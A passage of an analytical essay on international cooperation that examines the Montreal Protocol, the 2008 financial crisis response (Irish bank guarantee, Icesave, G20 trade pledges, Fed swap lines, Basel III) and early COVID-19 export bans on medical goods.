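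From 1983 the United States asked other countries to ban CFCs in sprays, as it had already done. The European Community, which had capped its production capacity, proposed a cap instead. Each side wanted a rule it already met, and neither gave way. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore committed governments to research, monitoring and cooperation but, as IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes, contained no controls. The delegates also passed a resolution asking the UN Environment Programme to continue work on a protocol about CFCs and to call a conference to adopt it, in 1987 if possible. They set that target two months before the paper on the ozone hole appeared.

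### How much the hole mattered

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay was about 40 percent below its 1960s level. According to Benedick, they had hesitated to publish a result so hard to believe. American and Japanese satellites had also measured the loss, but their software rejected readings so far below what the models predicted.

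Besl, in *By Fighting the Ozone Hole, We Accidentally Saved Ourselves*, writes that world leaders "swiftly assembled" after the discovery of the ozone hole. Sunstein also gives the discovery a large role, quoting an earlier study's judgement that it "dramatically transformed" the politics of the negotiations. Benedick disagreed. He testified that during the talks most scientists considered the hole an anomaly, since it did not fit the theory and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in the negotiating countries lived, and the models predicted no global loss from existing emissions for at least another twenty years. He saw the treaty as a preventive measure based on a theory that was still unproven.

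| Date | Event | State of knowledge about the hole |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis | No hole observed |
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention | Findings not yet published |
| May 1985 | Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin report the hole | Cause unknown |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Cause disputed |
| March 1988 | Ozone Trends Panel reports | Link to CFCs established |
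| June 1990 | London amendments | Link widely accepted |

Benedick had an interest in this account, because a treaty based on foresight reflects better on its negotiators than one based on fear, and he was also urging senators to act on climate change before all the evidence was in. But the terms of the treaty support his account. It required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, a compromise between the 95 percent cut that the United States wanted and the freeze that the European Community preferred. Models suggested that very little ozone would be lost with this cut, but the same models could not reproduce the hole. Delegates convinced that CFCs had caused the hole had reason to demand a much deeper cut. Scientists later concluded that the Antarctic loss would be permanent even if chlorine stayed at its existing level.

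Still, the plan had grown a lot since 1985, when the argument was about spray cans. The hole may have contributed. It frightened the public, and Sunstein cites an account that DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, came to support a freeze as a precaution after the discovery. There were other reasons too. In a 1986 assessment, about 150 scientists warned that continued growth in CFCs would cause large ozone losses. That September a coalition of around 500 American companies accepted international controls, three months before formal negotiations began. In 1987 the US Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask Ronald Reagan to press for deep cuts. Chance also played a part. The economist Eugenie Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, mentions that Britain, the leading European opponent of controls, handed over the European Community's rotating presidency during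 the talks, which left the negotiating to countries that favoured them.

The hole's effect on what came afterwards is much easier to see. While delegates finished the text in Montreal, researchers were flying a converted spy plane and a DC-8 over Antarctica to measure the gases there. About two weeks after the signing, they announced high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists set up by NASA, concluded that CFCs and related chemicals were responsible. (Sunstein lists this panel among the influences that led to Montreal, but its report came too late for that.) The US Senate had approved the treaty the day before the panel reported. Within two weeks of the report, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

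Governments then strengthened the treaty quickly. In London in June 1990, members agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and two years later in Copenhagen they brought the deadline forward to 1996. So the hole probably did more to strengthen the treaty than to create it. But the panel had also found small ozone losses over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan between 1969 and 1986. A loss over their own cities may have worried governments more than a larger one over Antarctica.

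If the crisis began with the British paper of May 1985, its first few weeks produced no agreement to cut anything. By May 1987 the talks were well advanced, but there was still no protocol. By 1995 the treaty passed all four tests of institution-building, with binding cuts, a secretariat, a shared fund and regular reporting.

### Whether the United States would have gained by acting alone

The EPA estimated the treaty's value to the United States and compared it with the value of making the same cuts alone. Sunstein took these estimates from *Environment and Statecraft*, a book by the economist Scott Barrett. The figures are in billions of 1985 dollars.

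| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

On these figures, acting alone would have produced about $65 in benefits for each dollar of cost, mainly by preventing skin cancer and cataracts. Without controls, the EPA expected more than five million additional American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. Forecasts that far ahead are unreliable, and the EPA chose a low discount rate, which gave deaths in the distant future a fairly large weight. But acting alone would still have been worthwhile unless the EPA had overstated the benefits more than sixtyfold.

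Acting alone, however, the United States would mostly have delayed the damage, because other countries' emissions were growing. By 2100 the ozone layer would have been depleted by 49 percent instead of 50. Cooperation was worth another $2.2 trillion to the United States at no additional cost.

The United States gained from cutting CFCs regardless of what other countries did, so Sunstein concludes that the ozone problem was not a prisoner's dilemma. It is closer to Kindleberger's account of leadership, although leading offered no such clear gain during the Depression, because lending to Austria in 1931 carried a real risk of losing the money.

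But the United States did not act on this scale by itself. After the ban on sprays, it made no other costly cuts for nearly a decade. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a response to Sunstein's paper, objects that national totals are a poor guide to what governments do. The ozone case supports this. Most of the people the treaty would save from cancer were children or not yet born, while the companies that would bear the costs already had lobbyists.

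Officials still used the numbers to win an argument inside the Reagan administration. The budget office was sceptical of deep cuts in CFCs, and the EPA favoured them. Some opponents suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, and Congress and the press ridiculed the idea. Then the president's Council of Economic Advisers found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, even on industry's own cost estimates. Reagan overruled the sceptics. Some people have suggested that he was influenced by having had skin cancers removed himself.

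Other governments had different interests. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, so a ban would cost it more. Many poorer countries had less to gain because skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem" and needed a "rich man's solution". For the world as a whole, the treaty's benefits still exceeded its costs. Drawing on a 1997 Canadian study, Sunstein roughly estimates the global costs up to 2060 at $235 billion and the benefits to fisheries, farming and materials at $459 billion, before counting any effect on health.

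### How the treaty made it costly to stay out

A treaty among willing countries had two weaknesses. A country that stayed out would benefit from the same ozone layer without paying to protect it. It could also attract CFC factories from member countries and sell the chemicals back to them, and then the members would have paid for cuts that did not happen. DuPont warned governments about the second problem and asked for as many countries as possible to join.

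Article 4 of the protocol restricted trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them within a year of the treaty taking effect, and agreed to restrict exports to them later. Members would also ban imports from non-members of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and consider banning goods made with CFCs, such as electronics. ADST, an American archive of diplomats' oral histories, has the recollections of an official responsible for the articles on controls, trade and developing countries. He recalls that the State Department paid for him to attend because the US Trade Representative's office had no budget for environmental negotiations.

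These restrictions took away most of the commercial advantage of staying out of the treaty, although outsiders could still benefit from the ozone layer without helping to protect it. The restrictions also became stronger as more countries joined, so each new member made joining more attractive for the rest, as in an assurance game. For example, a country that exports refrigerators loses little by staying out if only a few small markets belong to the treaty. Once the United States, Japan and the European Community have joined, it can't sell its refrigerators there or easily buy the CFCs to fill them.

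The negotiators also had to reassure the first countries to join. They agreed that the treaty would take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. No government would have to make cuts while most other large consumers carried on as before.

Trade restrictions helped bring countries into the Montreal Protocol, although they had helped divide countries in the 1930s. The main difference is that the Protocol's members imposed them under an agreed rule, and any country could escape them by accepting the same duties. According to Dugoua, economists have credited these restrictions with the treaty's almost universal membership. The evidence is fairly indirect, though, because we can't observe how many countries would have joined without them.

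The threat was also weaker against China and India, which had large home markets and could make their own CFCs. Their diplomats pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90 percent of CFCs. The 1987 text let developing countries increase their use up to a fixed limit for ten years before they had to cut it, but it contained only vague promises of aid.

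The Multilateral Fund, which members agreed on in London in 1990, filled this gap. Industrialised countries pay into it, and it covers the extra cost of switching to other chemicals or equipment in developing countries. Accounts of its first budget range from about $240 million to Sunstein's figure of $400 million. Part of the money depended on China and India joining, and both did within about two years. By staying out, they would now have lost the aid as well as the trade, and joining cost them much less than it would have in 1987.

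The protocol also required members to reconsider the controls at least every four years from 1990, using reports from panels of independent experts. A two-thirds majority that also accounted for enough of the members' consumption could tighten the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and the decision bound even members that had voted against it. Adding chemicals required an amendment, which each country had to ratify.

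This review clause made joining easier for governments that doubted the science, since they could accept a modest cut in 1987 and wait for better evidence. It also gave countries a reason to join early, because outsiders had no vote on rules that would affect their trade. Benedick thought the expert panels were central to the treaty's success. The list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 in 1987 to more than 90 by the time he testified. The experts are still at work, most recently on NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

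### Whether substitutes were ready

Many people think the treaty was easy because industry already had replacements for CFCs, and they usually cite DuPont's change of position. In the 1970s a senior DuPont executive told senators that no concrete evidence supported the link between chlorine and ozone loss, but by 1986 the company supported an international limit. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, attributes the change to DuPont's commercial prospects. The company had identified a leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. It applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the signing, and in 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of a market of a billion pounds by weight. European officials suspected at the time that American companies had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty so they could sell them.

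Dugoua tested this account by counting the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned each of 14 chemicals experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Very few mentioned them before 1987, and the number was not rising, but it rose steeply afterwards.

Chemical research in general might have grown in those years, so she compared the substitutes with other industrial chemicals that regulators class as hazardous air pollutants and that are unrelated to ozone. She selected 28 whose numbers had followed a similar trend before the treaty. Compared with this group, each substitute gained about 21 additional patents a year between 1988 and 1992, an increase of almost 400 percent over the pre-treaty average of 5.4. The increase for articles was more than 500 percent.

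About 40 percent of the patents mentioned more than one of the chemicals, so this method counted some patents several times. Dugoua therefore treated all 14 substitutes as a single group and compared it with a weighted mix of the other chemicals. The estimated increases were smaller but still large, at about 135 percent for patents and 180 percent for articles.

She also looked for signs that companies had been hiding finished inventions. If they had, they would have rushed to patent them before competitors could once the treaty made them valuable, and patents would have jumped suddenly. Instead, patents rose gradually, and the difference from the comparison group became statistically significant only in 1989, as one would expect if most of the work began after the signing.

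I don't think this shows that the treaty's text alone caused the increase in patents and articles. Dugoua's estimates cover everything that followed from the treaty, including the stricter rules of 1990 and 1992 and the American law that put them into effect. The proof that CFCs had caused the hole also came during this period. She found that patents rose just as much for substitutes not used in consumer products, so pressure from shoppers was probably not the main cause. But the proof could have convinced companies that a complete ban was coming. Patents and articles also measure research effort, some of which never led to a useful product.

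The story about DuPont can be reconciled with the patent evidence. Chemists knew roughly which molecules might work, because a good substitute had to resemble a CFC but contain less chlorine. They did not know how to make most of these molecules cheaply, whether the molecules were toxic, or how to adapt existing equipment. Manufacturers had started research in the 1970s but stopped around 1981, when they estimated that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Nobody would buy them at that price unless governments restricted the cheaper product. DuPont therefore had a promising chemical that was worth little without regulation, and good reason to want the regulation to bind its foreign competitors too.

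Companies could make some cuts easily by recycling CFCs, using less of them, or, for certain foams, switching to a chemical already in production. Cutting CFCs in air conditioning was much harder. When delegates signed in 1987, they could expect to meet the first targets without knowing how industry would manage without CFCs altogether. Benedick said the targets were initially beyond the best technology available, but the treaty showed companies that research would now be profitable. AT&T, for instance, helped to develop a circuit-board cleaner made from citrus fruit. C2ES (2015), an American climate policy organisation, concluded from past phase-outs that substitutes arrived on time and at much lower prices than expected.

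Dugoua describes the result as a ratchet. A modest but binding cut led companies to do research, that made further cuts cheaper, and governments could then agree to more. In Kingdon's terms, the solution available in 1987 was good enough to start with, though far from complete.

### Cuts that states might have made anyway

The most sceptical view of the protocol is that it recorded what governments were going to do anyway. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) made this argument in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, using estimates of how much countries cut their CFC emissions in the late 1980s. Economic theory predicts that if each country does what is best for itself, taking the others' cuts as given, richer countries will cut more, roughly in proportion to their income. They found nearly this pattern. In an earlier version of the study, *The Public Economics of the Montreal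 Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the differences in their cuts. The 1987 targets were therefore consistent with every country acting alone.

Ulrich Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that many of the emission figures in the data were estimates used to fill gaps, and that these estimates showed larger cuts than countries had reported to the UN. He thought the gap-filling method had itself created a link between income and cuts. When he repeated the analysis with the UN's figures, the proportional relationship disappeared.

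Murdoch and Sandler replied in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* (2009) that governments could respond only to the information available at the time, which was the dataset Murdoch and Sandler had used. They also warned that stocks of unsold chemicals could distort the UN figures for large producers. That warning is reasonable, but their first argument is less convincing. A government might respond to inaccurate figures about other countries, but the test depends on measuring its own actual cuts correctly. On balance, Wagner seems to have the stronger argument about the data, though his results do not prove that countries would have done nothing without a treaty.

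This dispute also affects Sunstein's argument. Citing Murdoch and Sandler, he says that many countries had no reason to defect because they cut their emissions early and by more than the treaty required. If Murdoch and Sandler's figures overstate the early cuts, the evidence for easy cooperation is weaker than he suggests. *Why cooperate?* by Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) examined countries' decisions to ratify and rejected free riding as an explanation. This finding is harder to interpret because the treaty's trade restrictions and other terms could have removed the reason to free ride.

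Even if Murdoch and Sandler are right, their conclusion applies only to the first targets. A government that would have made easy cuts by itself in the late 1980s would not necessarily have given up CFCs completely or paid for other countries to do so. The 1987 treaty set modest targets, but it also created the review process that produced the much stricter ones of 1990. I think the treaty probably required little of its strongest supporters beyond what they would have done anyway, but it changed what they and everyone else did next.

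### Recovery and compliance in 2026

Countries have phased out 99 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to World Meteorological Organization figures in Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026). CFCs last so long that the ozone layer recovers far more slowly than emissions fall. The organisation's latest ozone bulletin, WMO (2026), ranks the Antarctic hole of 2025 as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The ozone deficit over Antarctica peaked at 36.7 million tonnes on 29 September, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010.

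One year's small hole is weak evidence of recovery, because stratospheric weather also affects the hole's size. TASS's *Ozone hole shrinks to its smallest in decades in 2025* (2026), citing the same bulletin, reports that the holes of 2020 to 2023 were unusually large, probably because of natural variation. The longer trend is more persuasive. Celeste Saulo, the head of the WMO, says the layer has been recovering since 2000 and should recover fully within several decades.

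Compliance has been very good, with at least one serious exception. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the main banned chemicals, had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists later used measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The treaty relies on governments to report their own production, so without independent measurements of the air the violation might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Those measurements are now at risk. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing.

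## The 2008 financial crisis

Finance ministers in autumn 2008 had far less time to act than the ozone negotiators, and Ireland's finance minister had a single night. Within a few weeks, governments protected their own banks at their neighbours' expense, while central banks lent one another hundreds of billions of dollars.

The crisis began in the American housing market, where prices started to fall in 2006. More borrowers defaulted, and banks in the United States and Europe that had bought securities backed by their mortgages faced huge losses. Lenders could not tell which banks were in danger, so some markets for short-term loans began to freeze in August 2007. On 15 September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and panic spread around the world. Even a profitable bank could fail within days if its lenders refused to renew their loans.

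### Ireland's guarantee

On the evening of 29 September, Irish ministers and officials met in the prime minister's office. The regulator told them that the country's banks had enough capital but were running short of cash, especially Anglo Irish Bank. By early morning they had decided to recommend a state guarantee for six banks, covering their deposits and most of their debts, about €440 billion in all. In *Chapter 7* of its report, the Irish parliament's Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis found that nobody had taken official minutes. A senior finance official testified that he had expected the government's advisers to recommend against so broad a guarantee.

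Jean-Claude Trichet, then president of the European Central Bank (ECB), told the inquiry that Ireland had not coordinated with anyone and that he had learned of the guarantee from the media. But an Irish official recalled hearing that night that Trichet wanted no bank to fail, and EUobserver, a Brussels news site, reports that he had told the finance minister to save the banks "at all costs". These accounts are compatible, since Trichet may well have pressed Ireland to prevent a failure and left it to choose the method. The prime minister, Brian Cowen, also testified that no euro-area plan was coming.

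The guarantee made Irish-owned banks safer than their competitors. Ulster Bank, which operated in Ireland but belonged to the Royal Bank of Scotland, was not covered. According to *Chapter 8* of the inquiry's report, its former chief executive said that it lost billions in deposits within weeks. Savers could read about the guarantee in the newspapers, although the Irish regulator had told the guaranteed banks not to use it in their advertising.

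Britain complained that the Irish guarantee and a similar Greek one could draw money out of British banks (DW, *Europe Follows German Plan*). Germany had also opposed blanket guarantees, but on 5 October, after a first rescue of the mortgage lender Hypo Real Estate fell through, it promised to protect all private deposits, worth €568 billion. Denmark announced its own guarantee the same night, five days after Ireland's, becoming the fourth European country to do so (Thompson, 2008, *Pressure on UK to match German savings pledge*).

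Guarantees spread for much the same reason as export bans, because a government that holds back loses out to those that act. However, every government can copy a guarantee, and once they all have, none draws deposits from the others, whereas matching export bans leave everyone with less trade. The European Union also had state aid rules that it could apply at once. By 12 October Ireland had revised its scheme to admit foreign-owned banks that mattered to its economy, and the European Commission approved the new version in its *State aid* announcement.

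Ireland itself gained less than it had hoped. Patrick Honohan, who later ran its central bank, told the inquiry that the guarantee left the banking system in "suspended animation" for two years, because closing a bank would have forced the state to pay that bank's creditors immediately. Ireland then needed an international bailout. Yet Honohan thinks other choices in September 2008 would probably not have helped much, because the earlier lending boom did the worst damage.

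### Britain and the Icelandic banks

Britain soon took a harsher step. Landsbanki, one of Iceland's three large banks, had attracted about 300,000 British savers to its online service, Icesave. Icesave operated as a branch of the Icelandic bank, so Iceland's deposit insurance was primarily responsible for the savings. When Landsbanki failed in early October, the Icelandic government guaranteed deposits at home but not abroad.

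On 8 October the British Treasury froze Landsbanki's assets in Britain under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. The act also covers threats to the British economy, so the Treasury did not need to accuse anyone of terrorism, but many Icelanders were furious. Britain had some reason to worry that money would be moved to Reykjavik before British savers were repaid. Each government was protecting its own depositors, and the treaties between them did not say clearly who would pay if a whole banking system collapsed. Britain compensated its savers itself and lifted the freeze in June 2009. The argument over who should pay lasted until 2013, when the court of the European Free Trade Association ruled that Iceland had not broken European deposit insurance rules.

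In response to failures of this kind, British and American regulators, among others, moved towards requiring foreign banks to operate through local subsidiaries with their own capital, as *Legacies of the 2008 Crisis for Global Financial Governance* (Helleiner 2016) describes. Such a subsidiary can survive or fail under local control, whatever happens to its parent. One American regulator explained that global banks "may well die locally". These rules make another Icesave less likely, but they also divide the banking market along national borders, so part of the retrenchment of 2008 became permanent policy.

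### The trade pledge and the 1930s

G20 leaders met for the first time in Washington in November 2008 and promised not to raise new trade barriers. Within six months, 17 of the 20 members had broken the promise (Daniel Drezner, *The Irony of Global Economic Governance*, 2012).

Global Trade Alert, an independent group that tracks government measures affecting foreign business, counted many more breaches as time went on. The Lowy Institute's *Protectionism* quotes the group's estimate that a G20 government broke the pledge every three days. By the end of September 2009, the group had found 172 discriminatory measures by G20 members, according to GlobalCapital's *Trade barriers raised despite G20 pledge, report shows*. Global Trade Alert's *Unequal Compliance* (June 2010) put the worldwide total since the first summit at nearly 650. Some of the increase came from old measures that the group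 had only just discovered, and AJOT, a trade journal, reported that 2009 had turned out much worse than anyone knew at the time.

These counts help in judging whether governments kept their word, but they are a poor measure of how much trade was affected, because they include actions towards foreign investors and migrant workers as well as tariffs, and a minor licensing rule counts as much as a tariff on steel. Drezner cites estimates that new protectionist measures affected less than 0.8 percent of world trade in the first year after the peak of the crisis, and 0.2 percent in 2010, so although the G20 often broke its promise, most of the breaches were small.

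The early 1930s were very different, even though the 2008 shock was no milder. Drezner cites figures from the economists Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke showing that trade fell more than twice as far in the first nine months of the 2008 crisis as in the same period after the 1929 crash. Trade then recovered from the 2008 crisis.

| | After 1929 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| World trade four years later | 25% lower | More than 5% higher |
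| World industrial output four years later | About a third lower | 10% higher |
| New trade barriers | General tariff increases in 23 countries and quotas, bans or similar limits in 32, in the 16 months from September 1931 | Measures affecting less than 0.8% of world trade in the first year |

The barriers in the last row are in different units, so the table can't show exactly how much more protectionist the 1930s were. Trade also recovered partly because output did. Even allowing for both, governments closed far fewer markets in 2008 than in the 1930s.

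Eichengreen and Irwin's explanation of the 1930s tariffs fits this contrast well, since most large economies had no gold standard to defend in 2008 and their central banks could cut interest rates. Euro members were in a position rather like that of the gold countries because they could not devalue separately, but European law stopped them from putting tariffs on one another's goods.

Drezner adds that governments now had the World Trade Organization, with a working system for settling disputes. He gives American leadership little credit on trade. The United States bought 18.1 percent of the world's imports in 2001 but only 12.3 percent a decade later, and Congress had let the president's authority to negotiate trade deals expire. If he is right, an open trading system can survive a severe crisis without the leader Kindleberger thought it needed, as long as the rules already exist.

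### How a swap line works

Finance still needed a leader, because only one institution could create dollars. Many European banks had borrowed dollars for short periods to buy American securities. When lenders stopped renewing the loans, the banks needed dollars at once, and the ECB could create only euros. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, solved this problem with swap lines. The Federal Reserve's *Central Bank Liquidity Swap Lines* explains the procedure, which is easier to follow with some invented numbers:

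1. The ECB wants $10 billion for 84 days. The exchange rate is $1.25 per euro, so it sells the Federal Reserve €8 billion and receives $10 billion.
2. At the same time, the ECB agrees to buy back its €8 billion for $10 billion when the 84 days are over.
3. The ECB lends the dollars to European banks, which give it collateral.
4. The banks repay the ECB. It returns the $10 billion to the Federal Reserve, takes back its euros and pays interest. At 2 percent a year, the interest comes to about $47 million.

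If the euro falls to $1.10 in the meantime, the Federal Reserve loses nothing, because both exchanges use the original rate. If a European bank defaults, the ECB bears the loss and still owes the Federal Reserve the full $10 billion. The Federal Reserve therefore does not have to judge whether European banks are sound.

Between December 2007 and October 2008, the Federal Reserve opened dollar swap lines with 14 central banks. In mid-October it removed the limits for the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Swiss National Bank. A Dallas Fed circular (2008) said these lines would grow to meet "whatever quantity" of dollars was demanded. Use of the swap lines peaked at $583 billion that December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19*. The foreign central banks repaid everything, and the Federal Reserve reported no losses.

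Dollars were as scarce in 2008 as gold had been in 1931, but the Federal Reserve could create more of them at almost no cost, and doing so ended the competition for them. It also had a selfish reason to act, because foreign banks desperate for dollars would have dumped American securities and pushed up borrowing costs in the United States.

The Federal Reserve gave swap lines to Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea but turned down many other requests. Helleiner names India, Indonesia and South Africa among the countries it did not consider worthy of support. South Korea proposed a permanent system open to more countries, but American officials did not want to underwrite it. Several of the countries with doubts about future help then built alternatives. East Asian governments replaced their network of bilateral swaps with a joint fund of $120 billion in 2010 and doubled it in 2012, and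 Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa set up a $100 billion arrangement in 2014. These were also new institutions, but their members built them partly to avoid relying on the United States or the IMF.

### What the G20 created and what it enlarged

The other reforms came mainly through the G20. Its finance ministers and central bankers had met since 1999, and their heads of government began meeting in November 2008. This gave China, India and Brazil a place in discussions that the seven richest democracies had dominated.

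At their second summit, in London in April 2009, the leaders agreed to triple the IMF's resources to $750 billion. Before the crisis, its outstanding loans had shrunk to about $10 billion, and it was cutting staff. The leaders also backed $250 billion of special drawing rights, a reserve asset that the IMF gives its members, who can exchange it for currencies such as the dollar. It was the first new issue in almost three decades. Some countries that could have used the money still refused to borrow from the IMF. South Korea's finance minister would not ask for a loan because many Koreans resented the conditions the fund had imposed after the 1997 Asian crisis, so he found the swap line much easier to accept.

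The same summit created the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to coordinate financial rules. It replaced the Financial Stability Forum, founded in 1999, and had more members, more staff and a formal charter. Tim Geithner, the US Treasury secretary, called it a "fourth pillar" alongside the IMF, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. But its members accepted no legal obligations. A 2010 plan allowed sanctions against countries that did not cooperate, but only if all members agreed, so each member could block action against itself.

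Basel III, which the G20 approved in November 2010, set higher standards for bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Regulators negotiated it in about two years, after taking more than six over Basel II. They also limited total borrowing by requiring banks to hold capital against all their assets, including those classed as safe. But they set this minimum at about 3 percent of assets, so a bank that held no more than that would become insolvent if its assets lost more than about 3 percent of their value. Regulators still let large banks use their own models to calculate other requirements, and left each country to put the standards into law.

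| Reform | What existed before | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Swap lines | The Federal Reserve had used them since the 1960s | Far larger sums and more countries |
| G20 summits | Meetings of finance ministers since 1999 | Heads of government took part |
| IMF resources | About $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Financial Stability Board | Financial Stability Forum | More members, more staff and a charter |
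| Basel III | Basel II | More capital and a limit on total borrowing |

All five responses to the crisis enlarged or upgraded something older. The leaders' summit came closest to being a new institution, but by itself it is only a forum for declarations. The IMF increase qualifies as a shared fund, and the FSB narrowly qualifies as a standing organisation. Neither the FSB nor Basel III added a duty that one government could enforce against another.

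### Whether the system worked

Drezner concludes that "the system worked". He judges it by Kindleberger's three tasks for a leader (keeping markets open, lending long-term and providing emergency credit), all of which governments and central banks had done fairly well by 2012. Helleiner (2014), in *The Status Quo Crisis*, is gloomier. In 2008 politicians such as Nicolas Sarkozy and Gordon Brown called for a new Bretton Woods, but five years later the dollar was still dominant, financial rules still favoured markets, and the FSB was "remarkably toothless".

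Drezner and Helleiner disagree less than their titles suggest, because they started with opposite expectations. Drezner had feared a repeat of the 1930s and wanted to explain why he had been wrong, according to a review of his later book in Boston Review. Helleiner had publicly predicted a transformation and was explaining why it never came. A crisis can be managed well without changing the main institutions if they were already doing the most important things.

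Helleiner and Drezner disagree about who deserves credit for the response to the crisis. Helleiner notes that the Federal Reserve set up all its swap lines before the G20 leaders first met, and that drawings on them far exceeded IMF lending. He also thinks governments raised spending because of pressure at home, regardless of what they agreed at summits. Drezner cites Germany as a counterexample. Its finance minister mocked "crass Keynesianism" in December 2008, but its government enacted the world's third-largest stimulus the following year, after pressure from economists and other G20 members. German exporters were collapsing at the same time, so this case cannot settle whether G20 pressure caused the stimulus. Helleiner has the better argument on finance, because the swap lines came before the summits, but Drezner is more convincing on trade, because markets stayed open without US leadership.

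The crisis also tests whether states can build institutions when nobody has won a war. In 2008 they strengthened existing institutions and created almost no new ones. Conditions were otherwise unusually good, since all four circumstances that Eichengreen considers favourable to cooperation were present, including a system that governments wanted to preserve. The crisis started in the United States but did not weaken its position much, because investors everywhere wanted dollars. American officials could therefore help other countries and had little reason to accept new limits on themselves.

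In the first weeks after Lehman failed, governments competed to protect their banks while central banks cooperated. After two years the balance favoured cooperation, as governments had enlarged the IMF, created the Financial Stability Board and almost agreed on Basel III. After ten years the balance was less clear. The reforms had survived, but VoxEU had reported more new protectionism in 2013 than in 2009, and in 2018 the United States began a tariff war with China.

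### What remains in 2026

The swap lines have lasted best. The New Bagehot Project's *Swap Lines* describes how the Federal Reserve and five other central banks made theirs permanent in October 2013. The banks used them again in March 2020. The lines still depend on American goodwill. In August 2025, the economics blog Money and Banking warned that the Trump administration's willingness to abandon treaties could make allies doubt the American commitment to the swap lines too. In June, however, the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, had said that it was still prepared to use them.

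The IMF has kept its larger resources, and governments made part of the increase permanent in 2016, after the US Congress held up the change for five years. The FSB and Basel III also survive, and *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) cites both as products of the crisis. But Basel III is not fully implemented. Britain has postponed most of the final part until January 2027, and American regulators had not adopted that part by the end of 2025.

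The G20 has fared worse. Its leaders left their usual pledge to fight protectionism out of their 2018 declaration, and the United States boycotted the leaders' summit in Johannesburg in November 2025.

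## Export bans, closed borders and competition for vaccines in the COVID-19 emergency

In early 2020 hospitals ran short of masks, gloves and ventilators. These had to be manufactured, unlike the dollars that were scarce in 2008, which the Federal Reserve could create without limit. Demand rose in almost every country within a few weeks, and China, which had made about half of the world's masks, needed them first. Many governments tried to keep their supplies at home, and a year later they were competing for vaccines.

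### How many governments restricted exports

The export bans began in Asia in January, with Taiwan and then South Korea among the first (Tong, 2020, *Countries race to limit, ban exports of masks, ventilators, other gear*). On 11 March Evenett (2020), in *Tackling Coronavirus*, counted 24 countries that had limited exports of medical goods, and 16 of the bans were less than two weeks old. Ten days later Evenett (2020), the founder of Global Trade Alert, put the number at 54. It had reached 75 by the time Global Trade Review published *World Bank urges against export bans amid Covid-19 medical supply chain mayhem*. The WTO's April count was similar, at 80, but it also included curbs on food and toilet paper.

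Evenett told the same magazine that most governments had prepared badly and were afraid of losing supplies already in the country. In IDOS's *Export Curbs on Essential Goods in the Wake of COVID-19* (2021), he adds that many officials knew little about how the supply chains worked and blocked exports that foreign buyers had already paid for. As far as he knew, though, Australia, Canada and Japan let their manufacturers fill foreign orders throughout.

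*Trade policy responses to the COVID-19 pandemic crisis* (Evenett, Fiorini and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest record, tracking measures on medical goods and food week by week. The table shows the medical measures in force in the middle of each month and the share of world medical trade that export restrictions covered at the end of that month.

| 2020 | Export restrictions | Measures easing imports | Share of trade under export restrictions |
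|---|---|---|---|
| February | 6 | 13 | 1.4% |
| March | 49 | 24 | 6.4% |
| April | 120 | 141 | 7.4% |
| May | 126 | 170 | 4.6% |
| July | 109 | 172 | 4.5% |
| September | 114 | 183 | 4.3% |

From April onwards, more measures eased imports than restricted exports. This was not necessarily a sign of openness, because many governments did both for the same purpose. Cutting the tax on imported masks and banning the export of local ones were both meant to increase supply at home. Across 108 jurisdictions, those with 10 percent more export restrictions had about 5 percent more import reforms. The number of restrictions barely fell after May, although the trade they covered had shrunk by more than a third, so governments seem to have lifted some of the largest restrictions early and left many small ones in place.

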